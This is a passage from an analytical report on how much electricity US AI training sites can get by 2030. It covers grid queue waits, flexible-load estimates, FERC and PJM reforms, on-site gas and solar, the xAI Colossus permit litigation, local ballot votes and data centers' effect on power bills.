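The next table combines figures from Works in Progress, Song and colleagues, and Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026), which cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

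| Queue | Group | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants | US median, 2005 | Under 20 months |
| Power plants | US median, 2023 | 55 months |
| Power plants | US median, opened in 2025 | 5 years |
| Data centers | Dallas | 2.5 years |
| Data centers | Atlanta | 5 years |
| Data centers | Virginia | 7 years |

The median waits for power plants leave out withdrawn projects. They also reflect past conditions, since a plant that opened in 2025 typically applied around 2020, before PJM and other operators reformed their queues. Studies and negotiations seem to take up more than half of the time between applying and opening. For agreements signed in 2023, the median wait from request to signature was 34 months.

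The median wait rose by about two and a half months a year between 2023 and 2025. If waits for data centers were lengthening too, growth in AI power would slow. But the regional figures for data centers cover only one point in time, so they don't show whether those waits are lengthening.

Those regional figures cover the period from planning to connection. Song and colleagues estimate that a data center takes 18 to 36 months to build and that the grid work takes 5 to 10 years, so some finished buildings have no power.

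A developer that wants grid power at the start of 2030 would have to begin planning by mid-2027 in Dallas, and should have begun in early 2023 in Virginia. A 4 GW site would probably take longer, because few places can supply that much power without new high-voltage lines. But a frontier developer can choose its location, and none of the five largest AI sites is in Virginia.

### Why a local grid can be full

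Grid planners check whether the system can serve everyone at the hour of highest demand. Suppose a substation can deliver 500 MW, and its customers use 450 MW on the hottest afternoon of the year and 300 MW in a typical hour. The substation could supply a 150 MW data center for almost all of the year, but planners have to count only the 50 MW that is free on that afternoon.

Much of the equipment on a grid sits idle most of the time. In 2024, 42% of the capacity on the main Texas grid, run by ERCOT, went unused half the time. S&P Global found 70 GW of spare power nationwide, but a site can use spare power from elsewhere only if the lines can carry it there.

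Power lines are often full. When that happens, the grid operator has to run a more expensive plant on the customer's side of the line, even if a cheaper one is idle on the other side. Works in Progress reports that this congestion and similar inefficiencies cost the US $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than a year earlier. New demand also comes in large increments. The utility AES Ohio forecasts 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak.

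Planning rules make the problem worse. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that planners assume all large users will draw full power at the same time. When a data center brings its own generators and batteries, planners study each part separately, assuming it operates in the way that strains the grid most, and don't count how one part could offset another. These assumptions protect other customers, but they lead utilities to require upgrades for a peak that may rarely or never occur.

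The equipment needed for those upgrades is scarce. Average lead times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to an International Energy Agency finding cited by Song and colleagues. A survey of power plant developers found that transmission construction was the leading cause of delay. Faster paperwork doesn't help a project that has finished its studies and is waiting for a transformer.

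### What flexible load could free up

If peak demand is causing the delay, a data center could shorten its wait for a connection by using less power during peaks. A flexible load is a user that agrees to cut its draw from the grid for a limited number of hours.

The best-known estimate of how much this would help, from Duke University researchers, is that US grids could take on 76 GW of new load if that load cut its yearly electricity use by 0.25%. Song and colleagues put this at about 10% of the country's peak demand. It is also about three-quarters of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky thinks US AI data centers could reach by the end of the decade.

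The Duke researchers started from hourly records of past demand in the country's largest grid areas. They added a constant new load to each area and worked out how much it would have to cut so that the total never exceeded the area's past peak. They then looked for the largest load that could stay below that peak while losing only 0.25% of its yearly energy:

8,760 hours × 0.0025 ≈ 22 hours

The cuts are equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. A site that cut only a quarter of its load at a time would run at reduced load for about 88 hours a year.

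The method assumes that a grid can meet its past peak demand again, and for many more hours than before. This is doubtful in places, because old plants close. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, reports that PJM has already fallen short of its target for spare capacity. Growing demand from other customers may also take up the capacity that the method counts as available.

When demand is below its peak, not all of the grid's unused capacity is available. At a FERC conference in October, a manager from PJM (2026) said that the nearly constant draw of data centers makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in spring and fall, when owners usually take plants and lines out of service for maintenance.

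The Duke estimate also leaves out the power lines within each area. This matters a great deal for frontier training, because 76 GW spread over the country could supply hundreds of ordinary data centers even if no single site could draw 4 GW. The estimate is best read as a rough upper estimate of what existing power plants could support if the lines were adequate.

For an individual developer, though, accepting power cuts in return for an earlier connection looks like an excellent deal. Cuts totaling 0.25% of the year would waste about $20 million of what a 1 GW site costs to own and run, while a month of idleness wastes $660 million. Connecting one month earlier would therefore save as much money as 33 years of cuts would waste. Even if the utility demanded twenty times as many hours, or 18 days a year, the yearly cost would be about $400 million.

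Even if flexibility is cheap, not every data center offers it. According to the CSIS paper, this is because grid planners won't give faster service in return for a promise they can't check, and operators don't have the data to show how a site will behave. The author, Arushi Sharma Frank, proposes enforceable contracts and live monitoring in return for quicker connections. She also advises Emerald AI, which takes part in trials of flexible data centers, so she has an interest in the idea.

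### Whether training can pause

Developers can pause a training run and resume it from saved progress. If all 22 hours of cuts fell within a 100-day run, training would finish about a day late.

An operator can also reduce a training run's power use by slowing the chips down. Because the chips work in lockstep, the operator would have to slow all of them together, or the fast ones would wait for the slow ones. At a site that runs other work too, it may be easier to stop some experiments and leave the main run alone. Inference is harder to cut back because users are waiting for answers, though a company may be able to send their requests to another data center.

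Shutting down and restarting at a speed the grid can handle is harder. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central US, normally limits large loads to changes of 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 1 GW site needs 50 minutes to shut down and another 50 to restart. A training cluster can stop much faster, so it would need careful controls or batteries to smooth the change.

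On July 22 last summer, after a routine disturbance on the transmission system, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators without warning. PJM (2026) calls this the largest such transfer in its history and reports effects on voltage and frequency across the eastern US grid. Data centers can therefore already take gigawatts of demand off the grid quickly, but a grid operator can only use this ability if it controls the timing. In November, PJM proposed rules on when data centers must stay connected through a disturbance.

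EPRI is running a trial program with Google, Oracle, Nvidia, Emerald AI and several utilities, in which operators delay computing work and use batteries during hours of grid stress. In a separate trial with the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the company Verrus used a 70 MW testbed to show that a data center could cut its load quickly and disconnect smoothly from the grid, but the trial covered computing equipment other than GPUs. The CSIS paper describes no trial on a frontier training run. The engineering looks feasible, but utilities have little evidence yet on which to base a gigawatt-scale connection.

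### What the new rules change

In October 2025, the Energy Department asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large electricity users. According to the law firm White & Case, the main proposals covered users of 20 MW or more. Grid operators would study these users together with new power plants, and each user would pay for all the network upgrades it made necessary. PJM (2025) warned FERC that a uniform process would bring its own costs and delays, which were likely to undermine the aim of "speed to market".

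FERC took a slower route. In June 2026, it ordered the six grid operators it regulates to defend their rules or propose better ones, including faster studies and new services for flexible loads. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders don't themselves change any operator's rules. Major operators filed their proposals on November 16, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026).

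Since June, FERC has allowed SPP to connect a large user before the necessary upgrades or power plants are ready, if that user accepts interruptions. The arrangement can last up to seven years. SPP also has a separate, quicker process for power plants that serve a large user no more than two substations away.

PJM has tried several things at once, with mixed success:

- FERC approved an expedited track for new power plants in June. Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026) puts the limit at ten requests a year.
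- At FERC's direction, PJM is creating an interruptible service for data centers that share a connection with a power plant. They can use it while they wait for upgrades, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains.
- PJM wanted the power to cut off large users that hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's market monitor that sought to let PJM refuse large loads, as RTO Insider reports.
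- PJM planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply. After utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630 MW, as reported by Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. This supports the skeptics, who had argued that utilities' forecasts were too high.

In the most ambitious proposal, made in November, PJM would study new plants and large users together and cut the time for studies from two years to one (PJM, 2026). Developers would have to show earlier that they have the money and are ready to build. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

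Not all large customers support the joint queue. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that it would slow down both power plants and customers. His opposition deserves some weight because he works for an association of corporate energy buyers, who would gain from faster connections. Many data centers now deal mainly with their utility, so a year-long joint study could add time for one whose utility works quickly.

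Texas sets its own connection rules because FERC doesn't regulate ERCOT the way it regulates other grid operators. Senate Bill 6, a state law from 2025, sets connection standards for users of 75 MW or more. Song and colleagues report that ERCOT now favors projects that are ready to build, checks for duplicate requests, penalizes delays and gives priority to sites that bring their own power. Power plants in Texas can connect before all the upgrades are finished if they accept having their output cut when the lines are full. Other operators offer this too, but developers there choose the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of the capacity they propose, because only plants with guaranteed service can earn payments for being available at peak times.

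The savings in the next table are rough estimates. A rule that speeds up studies can save at most the time the studies take, and one that lets a data center connect before upgrades are finished can save at most the time the finished building would otherwise wait for the grid. With construction taking 18 to 36 months, that wait is at most about a year in Dallas, two to three and a half years in Atlanta, and four to five and a half in Virginia. The actual saving would be smaller, since even an interruptible site needs a substation and a line.

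| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's June orders | Operators have replied | None until FERC approves new rules |
| PJM's joint study | Awaiting FERC's decision | Up to 12 months, possibly none for some data centers |
| PJM's expedited track | Approved | 12 to 18 months for up to ten plants a year |
| PJM's interruptible service beside plants | Partly approved | 12 to 48 months |
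| SPP's interruptible service | Approved | 12 to 36 months |
| PJM's plan to cut off users without new generation | Mostly rejected | None |
| Texas rules | Largely in force | A few months, mostly from removing speculative requests |

Interruptible service could therefore help a large training site far more than faster studies would. Even if FERC approves PJM's joint study in March 2027, a power plant that enters at once will finish its studies in spring 2028, leaving less than two years to build it before 2030. A data center with interruptible service doesn't have to wait for that plant if the existing grid has spare power in most hours and a line to the site.

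## Generating power on site and building new plants

A developer can avoid both queues by building its own power plant beside the data center. It has to find turbines, solar panels or fuel cells, and usually needs permits to run them. In *US Grid Constraints* (2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

SemiAnalysis bases this on the grid's small gains in firm power, which comes from generation that can run whenever it is needed, whatever the weather. It forecasts opening dates for new US plants and expects more than 20 GW each of solar and batteries a year, but less than 10 GW of gas in both 2026 and 2027. Together, that is around 50 GW a year of rated capacity. Counting only the capacity planners can rely on from each source, SemiAnalysis finds a net gain of barely 15 GW a year (about 30%), rising to 20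 GW or more by the end of the decade. Data centers alone added around 13 GW of demand in 2025, and factories and households need some of the new supply too.

Many plants that get through the grid queue are still never built. Since 2020, developers in PJM's territory have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas projects. The main causes were denied permits, supply-chain delays and financing that fell through.

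### Ways to generate gigawatts

The table compares the main power sources. The costs come from a model by Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, explained below in the section on waiting costs.

| Source | Time to power | Cost per kWh | Orders and additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 4–6 years | Approaches grid prices in the largest plants | 52 GW ordered from GE Vernova in 2026, worldwide |
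| Small gas turbines | Months, if rented | 25–30 cents for a 10–20 MW plant | 69 temporary turbines at one site in Mississippi |
| Piston engines and fuel cells | Faster than large turbines | – | 2 GW a year planned by one fuel cell maker |
| Solar with batteries, off the grid | About 2 years, in theory | 27 cents in West Texas | Over 20 GW each of solar and batteries a year, nearly all for the grid |
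| Restarted nuclear | A few years | – | About 2.2 GW planned in total |
| New nuclear | 5–10 years | – | Little or nothing before 2030 |

Large gas turbines are the usual way to produce this much firm power. The most efficient plants also use the turbine's exhaust heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that turbines and their transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A gas plant that once took two years to develop therefore takes at least four.

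The backlog at GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, has grown much faster than its output. The company reported that its orders and reservations rose from 62 GW to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. They reached 116 GW by mid-2026 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), when the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The Russian trade site ServerNews (2026) reports that the company expects the total to reach at least 130 GW by the end of the year, and that its average price per kilowatt will be almost 50% higher than in 2025.

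GE Vernova aims to make 24 GW of gas turbines a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. At that rate, 130 GW would take almost five and a half years to make. Only about a fifth of the company's gas customers are data center operators. The others include utilities, and terminals that liquefy gas for export are also driving demand (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026).

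Some of that backlog may never become power plants, because it includes reservations that are not yet orders. SemiAnalysis has warned that turbine orders may be at a temporary peak, and it sees many more turbines for sale on the secondary market. A developer that didn't reserve a turbine early enough may therefore be able to buy one there.

Smaller machines have eased the shortage more than many people expected. They include small turbines, some adapted from aircraft engines, piston engines like those in ships, and fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that companies such as Bloom Energy, Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä have sold a lot of this equipment directly to data center operators. Bloom, which makes fuel cells, said in 2025 that it would double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of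 2026.

Powering a large site with on-site gas takes many small generators. The developer Crusoe has applied for an air permit for up to 933 MW of gas generation at a Texas campus called Goodnight. SemiAnalysis expects about 665 MW of it to come from 19 turbines of 35 MW each. A 4 GW training site would need about 115 turbines of that size, plus spares. Small plants also burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than large ones, though developers seem willing to pay for the extra fuel.

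Nuclear plants can add little before 2030. At the end of 2025, owners were working to restart three closed US reactors, Palisades in Michigan, Crane in Pennsylvania and Duane Arnold in Iowa. Together they have a capacity of about 2.2 GW, and few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. According to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*, new reactors are feasible in five to ten years. Amazon plans a 1.2 GW data center beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, but that plant already runs, so the deal to supply Amazon adds no generating capacity.

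### The Colossus turbines

In 2024, xAI rented gas turbines to open its 140 MW Colossus 1 site in Memphis in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers, which found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. Residents of Boxtown, a majority-Black neighborhood nearby, fought the turbines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, later alleged in a legal complaint that xAI had installed them without air permits.

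xAI used the same approach on a larger scale for Colossus 2, with turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, less than ten miles from Boxtown. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* gives August 1, 2025, as the date when, according to the lawsuit, the company began installing and running them. Mississippi's environmental regulator had decided that they didn't need air permits because they were "mobile" and would stay for less than a year. As DeSoto County News explains, the regulator's reasoning was that each turbine would remain attached to a flatbed trailer. But federal law treats a turbine as stationary if it doesn't move while it works.

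The NAACP sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines. In June, the Justice Department sided with xAI (Route Fifty, *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*, 2026). According to a supporting statement, hindering xAI could weaken the US military, which uses a version of the company's Grok model. A month later, the company, by then called SpaceXAI, said it would need a year to remove all the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, 2026).

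On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Earthjustice, an environmental law group suing on the NAACP's behalf. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026) reports that the judge thought the regulator had misread the Clean Air Act when it let the company run 69 turbines without a permit. The regulator replied that the ruling doesn't bind it and that the company can still appeal.

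SpaceXAI has also told investors that Mississippi may fine it up to $6.1 million for starting construction in Southaven without water permits. That is far less than the cost of leaving a finished site idle, so fines of this size won't make a developer wait. A court order to switch the turbines off would matter far more. If other judges read the law the same way, developers will have to get air permits before they start their turbines, and few will be able to match the 122 days in Memphis.

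### What a year of waiting costs

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, compared power sources that take different amounts of time to build. They modeled a site with 100,000 H100 chips at 4,317 locations across the continental US. For each location, they found the cheapest design for an isolated gas plant and for solar with batteries, then compared both with a grid connection. The isolated plants had to meet the site's full demand in at least 99% of hours.

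The usual way to compare power plants is to divide the lifetime cost of each plant by the electricity it produces, with future costs and electricity discounted. Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing that the developer loses before the power arrives:

speed-adjusted cost = (building costs + running costs + value of idle chips) ÷ electricity delivered

Each term is discounted by 7% a year. The researchers value an hour on one GPU at $2.40, the market price for renting an H100, because an owner with nothing better to do with a chip could rent it out. A year's wait therefore costs:

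100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion

The site needs equipment for a peak of 131 MW but draws about 105 MW on average, so it uses roughly 0.92 billion kWh a year. At the 8.34 cents per kWh in Epoch AI's cost model, that electricity costs $77 million a year, and waiting one year costs as much as 27 years of grid power at that rate.

The next table applies the formula to several cases, using the paper's inputs and 27-year period. The grid price is the paper's figure for Houston. The gas prices are rough assumptions based on the paper's results for plants of different sizes, and the one-year wait is also an assumption. All costs are in cents per kWh.

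| Source | Wait | Power | Idle chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries, West Texas | 2 years | 27 | 41 | 68 |
| Cheap grid power, short queue | 3 years | 5.5 | 64 | 70 |
| Cheap grid power, long queue | 5 years | 5.5 | 119 | 124 |
| Gas plant | 4 years | 15 | 90 | 105 |
| Gas plant, built faster | 3 years | 15 | 64 | 79 |
| Small gas turbines, available soon | 1 year | 30 | 19 | 49 |

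Solar power from an isolated plant costs about five times as much as grid power in this example, but it is still slightly cheaper than waiting three years for the grid. In the paper's main results, solar with batteries is the cheapest choice in 85% of locations, and the grid is cheapest in the rest. If developers can build a gas plant in three years instead of four, solar is cheapest in 55% of locations, gas in 35%, and the grid in 9%. The locations where gas is cheapest are mostly in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest and the Pacific Northwest.

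The winning solar design uses direct current throughout. Solar panels produce direct current, batteries store it and chips run on it, so converting it to alternating current wastes energy and requires expensive inverters. Skipping the conversion saves 18% on average.

### How far to trust the result

Newkirk and colleagues argue convincingly that developers should care more about speed than the price of power. Their conclusion that solar is usually the best choice is much less certain.

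The largest problem is that the model leaves out the fastest sources of power, such as piston engines, fuel cells and rented turbines. Gas plants take three or four years in the model because developers order new turbines and wait for them. In the table's last row, small turbines that start after a year beat every other option, even at 30 cents per kWh. That explains why developers in a hurry have mostly chosen gas.

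The two-year estimate for solar comes from an earlier study and industry experts, and it is untested at this scale. When Reinhardt wrote *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025), he knew of no data center that ran mainly on its own off-grid solar power, although he works for a company in this field and would like to see one. Newkirk and colleagues add that some safety equipment for large direct-current systems isn't on the market yet.

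Their estimates of grid delays are also rough. They have no comparable data for large users, so they use the time that power plants spend waiting to connect to the grid. A data center in Dallas may connect sooner than they estimate, and one in Virginia may connect later.

Valuing a GPU-hour at its rental price of $2.40 could be too high or too low. The rental price covers a building and electricity as well as the chip, so a developer that hasn't bought its chips yet loses less than $2.40 by waiting, and it could buy better chips later. If a GPU-hour were worth $1.61, grid power would be cheaper than solar in about half of the locations. But $2.40 may be too low for the leading developers. It works out at $2.1 billion a year for a 131 MW site, or $16 billion a year per gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic earns tens of billions of dollars a year per gigawatt.

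A frontier training site would also be much larger than the one in the model, as Colossus 2 already is. A large solar plant costs about the same per kilowatt-hour as a small one, but gas gets much cheaper with scale, so a larger site would favor gas.

Running a data center mostly on solar power would also take a lot of land. Reinhardt describes a design that gets 90% of its energy from the sun and the rest from gas. Supplying 500 MW around the clock takes about 5 million panels, which cover 19.7 square miles. Supplying 4 GW would take nearly 160 square miles, about seven times the area of Manhattan. An earlier study he cites found enough suitable land in the Southwest for more than 1,200 GW. But a developer would still have to buy thousands of adjoining acres and get permission to build on them, and Newkirk and colleagues assume this takes no extra time.

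Weather limits the choice of sites further. An isolated solar plant has to supply power through the longest cloudy spell of the year, so its cost depends much more on the worst five days than on the yearly average. The researchers compare two places with about the same yearly sunshine. Power costs 21 cents per kWh in western Colorado but 61 cents in a foggy part of northern California.

### Keeping an isolated plant steady

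Training is a difficult load for a small power plant because all the chips raise and lower their power draw at almost the same moment. They run at full power while they calculate and draw less while they exchange results. Newkirk and colleagues report that the draw of a single eight-GPU server can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds. If all 12,500 servers at a 100,000-GPU site each drew 2 kW less at once, the site's load would fall by 25 MW, about a quarter of its average.

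On a large grid, many generators share a sudden change in load, but an isolated plant has only a few. When the load suddenly falls, the fuel valves can't respond within milliseconds, so the turbines keep receiving the same amount of fuel and speed up, which raises the frequency of the current. If the frequency moves too far, safety equipment disconnects the generators, and the training run stops.

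The plant therefore needs equipment between the generators and the chips to absorb or release power almost instantly. Batteries can do this if they have grid-forming inverters, which set the voltage and frequency themselves instead of following a grid. In the solar designs, Newkirk and colleagues put a small battery beside each block of computers drawing up to about 2 MW. These batteries change the cost of energy by 1% or less.

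A more cautious design converts all the power for the computers to direct current and back, which shields the generators from the swings. This design adds about 6% to the cost of energy. For the 100,000-GPU site, that is roughly $18 million a year, the value of about three days of computing. In an all-direct-current system, the batteries have to hold the voltage steady. If they react too slowly, the site may also need supercapacitors, which store less energy but release it faster.

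When a generator fails, an isolated site can't draw replacement power from a grid, so it has to own spare generators or accept some outages. For training, accepting outages is often cheaper. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that raising the share of hours with full power from 90% to 99% avoids about 20 cents per kWh in lost computing. Going from 99% to 99.9% avoids only about a tenth as much, which is less than the extra solar panels and batteries would cost at any location they checked.

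Developers seem willing to accept less reliable power for AI data centers. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for only 99% uptime and have no backup generators. Those generators cost around $1 million per megawatt, so leaving them out of a 4 GW site would save about $4 billion.

Many developers plan to use on-site power only until they get a grid connection, although Meta has designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM's grid. Texas has made it easier to combine on-site and grid power. Under rules that took effect in July, a 1,000 MW site can connect by promising never to draw more than 100 MW from the grid, and supply the rest itself.

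### How much could open by 2028 and 2030

SemiAnalysis says US data centers could have more than 40 GW of on-site power by 2028, and it expects yearly demand for the equipment to pass 50 GW by 2029. These figures are very high, and they depend on its forecast that the US will add 84 GW of data centers in 2030 alone. S&P Global's forecast implies that data centers' use of grid power will grow by an average of only 24 GW a year. On-site power could account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

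Developers will probably build much less on-site power than they plan, since large users in Texas have reached only about half of the load they requested. If developers build a quarter to a half of the planned 40 GW, on-site power will reach 10 to 20 GW by the end of 2028.

A reasonable estimate for on-site capacity at the end of 2030 is 30 to 60 GW, most of it gas-fired. McKinsey expects the US to be 30 to 55 GW short of power in 2030, a gap that on-site plants would have to fill. Estimates based on equipment supply are similar. If a fifth of GE Vernova's planned output went to data centers, that would be about 5 GW a year, or 15 GW from 2028 to 2030. Its competitors might supply about another 15 GW, and engines, fuel cells and solar plants could add 10 to 20 GW. The estimate also includes the 10 to 20 GW already open by the end of 2028 and allows for some overlap. It could easily be wrong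 by a factor of two, since GE Vernova sells worldwide and data centers may order more or less than a fifth of its turbines.

Until 2028, the main limit is how much generating equipment developers can get. After that, permits and gas supply may matter more. The National Center for Energy Analytics, which favors gas, estimates that most of the 75 to 100 GW of generation needed for AI by 2030 will have to run on gas, and that US gas production would need to rise by 10% to 20%. New export terminals will need about as much additional gas over the same years.

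Even 10 GW is enough for two 4 GW training sites, if developers concentrate it there instead of spreading it over dozens of smaller data centers. But a developer that wants 4 GW on site by the start of 2030 can't count on large turbines it orders today, because GE Vernova is already booking deliveries for 2031. It would need to have a turbine reservation, buy one from someone else, or start work on a solar plant by the end of 2027. Otherwise it would need a hundred or more small turbines, and a court might stop it from running them without permits.

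## Public opposition and who pays

A developer that has turbines, gas and a grid connection still needs permission to build. Local governments control zoning, and states decide how utilities charge for power. In some places, voters can decide directly, and in 2026 they nearly always voted against data centers.

### The votes of November 3

Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on data centers on the November 3, 2026 ballot. Voters favored limits in 40 of them, and more than half of the measures were in Ohio.

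| State | Measures | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 21 | Approved 3 full bans, 8 partial bans, 2 zoning rules, 1 voter-approval rule and 1 financial guarantee; rejected 4 rezonings, 1 set of terms for a developer and 1 non-binding statement of support |
| Illinois | 7 | Approved 2 non-binding statements of opposition; rejected 5 of support |
| Maine | 4 | Approved 1 partial ban and 3 six-month moratoriums |
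| Kansas | 3 | Approved 3 partial bans |
| California and Florida | 1 each | Approved full bans |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Required a vote on one site if it costs over $450 million |
| Nevada | 1 | Refused to allow data centers in one area |
| New Jersey | 1 | Rejected a non-binding statement of support |
| North Dakota | 1 | Rejected a review requirement (the one exception) |

Nine of the 40 results are non-binding. The other 31 are legally binding but typically apply to only one town or one piece of land. Some of the partial bans cover only large data centers, but they would still rule out any frontier training site. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 20 MW, and a 4 GW site would use 200 times that.

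The 40-to-1 result probably exaggerates how unpopular data centers are nationally, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organized. But six earlier local votes went the same way. In December, voters will decide two more measures in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

The votes had almost no effect on frontier training. Four of the five largest AI sites are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas and Georgia, which had no measures. The fifth, Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, is already running, and Bonatesta mentions no measure there. The three sites that Epoch AI expects to set power records in 2028 are in Louisiana, Indiana and Wisconsin. Wisconsin's only measure concerned a different site, in Janesville.

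### What people object to

Arshad reports a summer 2026 survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in which 61% of adults, and 70% of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group that favors building data centers, acknowledges that over half of Americans strongly oppose having one near their home and that over half blame data centers for rising electricity prices.

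The poll questions are about data centers nearby. Someone who opposes one in their own town may not mind one farther away, so the polls are better evidence that developers will have to look harder for sites than that the country wants to stop building. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control among voters' concerns. A company can pay to fix the first, but it will have more trouble with people who don't want the building at all.

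### State laws and the courts

Delaware has gone furthest. In August 2026, Governor Matt Meyer signed a package of bills that State of Delaware News' *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026) presents as a response to rising utility costs. Under the main rule, described in Direct Message News' *Delaware just became the first state to bar data centers* (2026), a data center can't draw power from the grid unless it brings its own clean supply. The package also removes data centers from a state tax incentive program and aims to stop utilities from spreading the cost of grid upgrades across household bills.

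If "clean" excludes gas, the rule nearly bans frontier training sites. With Reinhardt's off-grid solar design, a 4 GW site would take up about 8% of Delaware's land. But Delaware has none of the largest AI sites, so the law matters mainly as a model for larger states.

Pennsylvania chose a much milder law in July. It requires data centers to report their energy use every year and PJM to give state regulators more insight into its demand forecasts (DiGangi 2026, *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*). The Ohio and Texas rules on large users fall in between, since they let developers build but make them commit money or meet technical standards.

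Opponents of these laws have some grounds to challenge them in court. In many states, a developer that already holds permits, or has spent heavily in reliance on them, has a right to finish its project, so a new ban may apply only to later ones. States can also override their towns. A challenge to Delaware's law might argue that it interferes with wholesale power markets, which FERC regulates. But FERC deferred to the states when it rejected PJM's plan to cut off large users, which suggests that states have considerable power over who connects. The lawsuit that most directly threatens a frontier site concerns air permits for the turbines at Colossus 2 rather than a local ban.

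### Whether data centers raise bills

The evidence on electricity bills seems contradictory. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that, in recent years, states where electricity use grew tended to have lower average prices as a result. But Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor for PJM, blames data centers for billions of dollars of extra costs.

The lower prices arise because much of a utility's cost is fixed, and higher sales spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kWh, at an average price of 10 cents per kWh. A new data center then buys another 2 billion kWh. If the grid has room for it and serving it costs an extra $100 million a year, the average price falls to 9.2 cents. If the utility has to build new plants and lines, and the extra cost is $300 million a year, the average price rises to 10.8 cents.

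PJM has very little spare capacity. It holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available when demand peaks, and every plant that wins receives the same price. Monitoring Analytics (2026) calculates that existing and forecast data centers added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, or 46.2% of the total. In the latest auction they added $6.3 billion, or 38.2%. Utility Dive (2026) converts Monitoring Analytics' results into $10.48 per megawatt-hour for the first seven months of 2026, which was 9% of the wholesale price. This figure excludes any effect data centers had on the price of electricity itself or on transmission costs.

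Data centers explain only part of the increase in the region. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* reports that wholesale power cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. The auctions account for $13.22 of that rise, or about a third. Most of the rest came from higher energy prices.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM instead. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the industry. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how many power plants it needs, and estimate that errors in it will have cost the region's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They and the monitor could both be right. When supply is tight, a small change in either demand or the planning model moves the auction price a lot, so removing either cause could save much of the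 same money.

Across four grids, data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025, according to Arshad's account of a *Nature Energy* study by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University. Feng and You also estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6% to 10% to the bill if utilities passed it on in full. The burden fell hardest on lower-income and rural households.

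The smallest estimate comes from a working paper by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. They found that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40 at the utilities they studied, according to *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026). Industrial prices probably rose more because wholesale power makes up a larger share of industrial customers' bills.

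| Research | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab | Average retail prices by state | Lower where electricity use grew |
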